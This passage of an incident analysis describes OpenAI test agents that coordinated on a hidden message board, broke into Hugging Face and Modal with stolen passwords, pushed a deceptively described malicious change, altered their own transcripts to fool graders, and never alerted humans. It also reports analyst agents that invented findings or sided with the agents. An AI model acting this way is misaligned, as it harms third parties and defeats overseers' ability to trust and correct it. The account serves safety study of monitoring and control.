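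A few agents refused. OpenAI quotes one that saw others breaking into Hugging Face and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." Some agents took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. Others set narrower limits. One gained the power to restart or delete Hugging Face's working servers and decided not to use it because of the ethical risk, but it kept using the stolen passwords.

In the clearest case of a successful objection, an agent realised that it could email the owner of a private dataset from a system the agents had broken into. It asked the others on the board to consent or veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent obeyed.

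The agent that objected, recorded as 38148C, was probably the same one that had found and posted the Hugging Face passwords the day before the attack. An agent's refusal to take one harmful step is therefore poor evidence about what it will do next.

None of the objections reached a person. Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts for agents that thought of alerting people and found between three and six, but none of them did it. One decided that reporting exposed passwords was not its task, and another wrote, "We can notify? No user." An agent that saw a private key in a log called for urgent containment, but it posted the call on the board, where the readers were other agents.

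Even if an operator gives agents a way to report problems to a person, this case suggests that many would not use it unless told to. But the agents' doubts were plain in their reasoning traces, so a monitor could have passed them on.

### What monitoring might have done

OpenAI already had monitors reading the reasoning traces from many of its most advanced training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but they didn't cover these tests. It later ran its monitors on the record of the tests and concluded that its current system would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face.

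The dates make this plausible. The main board opened at about 11 p.m. UTC on 8 July, and the agents first got private data from Hugging Face's servers almost 54 hours later, at 4.38 a.m. on 11 July. But on 9 July they also took control of software that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service. OpenAI doesn't say exactly when the alert would have come, so it might have been too late to prevent the Modal takeover.

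The result also benefits from hindsight. For its review of past runs, OpenAI improved its monitor's ability to find the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. It doesn't say whether the system in its estimate had the same improvements. It also doesn't give a false alarm rate, which could be high in a test where every agent is supposed to be hacking something.

An alert also has to make somebody act. Staff had several chances before the attack, as this table shows:

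| Date | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. | The leaders who handled the problems in July didn't know about the board or understand its importance. |
| 27 June | A security tool reported suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to test agents that were using a message board. | The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. |
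| 4 and 5 July | Heavy use by agents crashed the software server. Staff found that somebody had taken administrator control of it. | Staff rebuilt the server, which erased the board. The tests resumed on 7 July. |
| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual use of internal accounts. By then agents had broken into OpenAI's own systems. | Staff stopped the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day. |

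Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but wrote "should have" in the summary it published the same day.

In May, one team had seen some odd behaviour and nobody knew where it would lead, so it is fair to say that the danger was clear only in hindsight. That defence is weaker for July. By then, agents had communicated without permission, reached the internet and taken over an internal server, and OpenAI restarted the tests without monitoring the agents' reasoning. Different groups of staff knew different parts of this but, like the agents in a hidden-profile task, didn't put them together in time.

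OpenAI has since changed its rules so that serious alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. The company is also developing a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers.

Blocking dangerous actions might have helped more than watching for them. OpenAI's coding product has a mode in which a second model reviews risky commands before they run. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. OpenAI also found, in a new test based on ExploitGym, that giving agents the instructions and surrounding software its customers' agents normally have could make them over 100 times less likely to break into systems outside the task. Both safeguards existed before July, but OpenAI hadn't applied them to the original tests.

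### How the investigators read the record

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the original reasoning traces, and 1.2 million entries from the board, most of which were fragments of files. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only some of them. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, which the investigators took some time to notice. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

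The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen passwords to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made it look harmless. The analyst that reported this didn't make clear that it was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had another analyst review the case, and it suggested that the first report may have overstated the problem. One reason it gave was that the other agents on the board had approved the change, which the agents had also treated as meaningful.

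GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that took part in the attack. The investigators didn't notice any analyst lying to them, but they weren't confident they would have detected it. Anderson argues that monitors should preferably come from a different model family than the agents they watch. The same advice applies to analysts, although a different model might also have taken the agents' side.

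Incomplete data was another problem. OpenAI estimated that the investigators' first set of roughly 285 transcripts contained only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. To test how complete a later, larger set was, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They found the exact action that produced 93 of the messages and the likely author of six more. Any overseer can use this method to estimate how much of a team's activity a record contains.

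The investigators' conclusions changed as the data improved. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra recalls first believing that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal answers. The team didn't discover until the second-to-last day that agents had been altering their own transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, showed a command or result that didn't match what had happened. All the cases the team found were small tests, and the agents were trying to fool the grader, not people.

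OpenAI, however, reports that no such attempt it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two accounts may describe different logs. The agents made no visible effort to disguise their reasoning traces, which is largely why the investigators could reconstruct their motives.

### How far one incident can be generalised

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their work. The agents also ran with reduced safeguards, because the test was meant to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The incident therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents in ordinary products would behave like this. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the test, and only about 1,200 are known to have used the main board. The investigators studied the agents that used it, so their figures are weak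 evidence about the rest.

Although this is a single case, it shows that agents meant to be isolated can build a working organisation within a day, and that some will do things they have just described as wrong because another agent told them to. Agents from at least one other company have also coordinated without permission. Anderson cites a UK AISI report that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate between separate test runs.

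Cotra goes much further, giving a personal view that the incident is more than halfway from the cheating seen six months earlier to a full takeover by AI, and that future groups may hide their tracks better. This is a forecast about later models, and the record supports only part of it. The agents showed great ambition and cooperation, but investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents were trying to hide from people.

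Some of the conditions may be less unusual than OpenAI's description suggests. The first message on the earlier board, on 12 May, came from an agent in a training run that couldn't reach a protein database file it needed and asked whether another agent had it. The request had nothing to do with hacking, and missing files and broken links are common in office work too. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising that a task is broken and for asking or stopping safely. An operator who can't train the model can at least write into the mandate that "this can't be done" is an acceptable answer, and name the person who should receive that answer.
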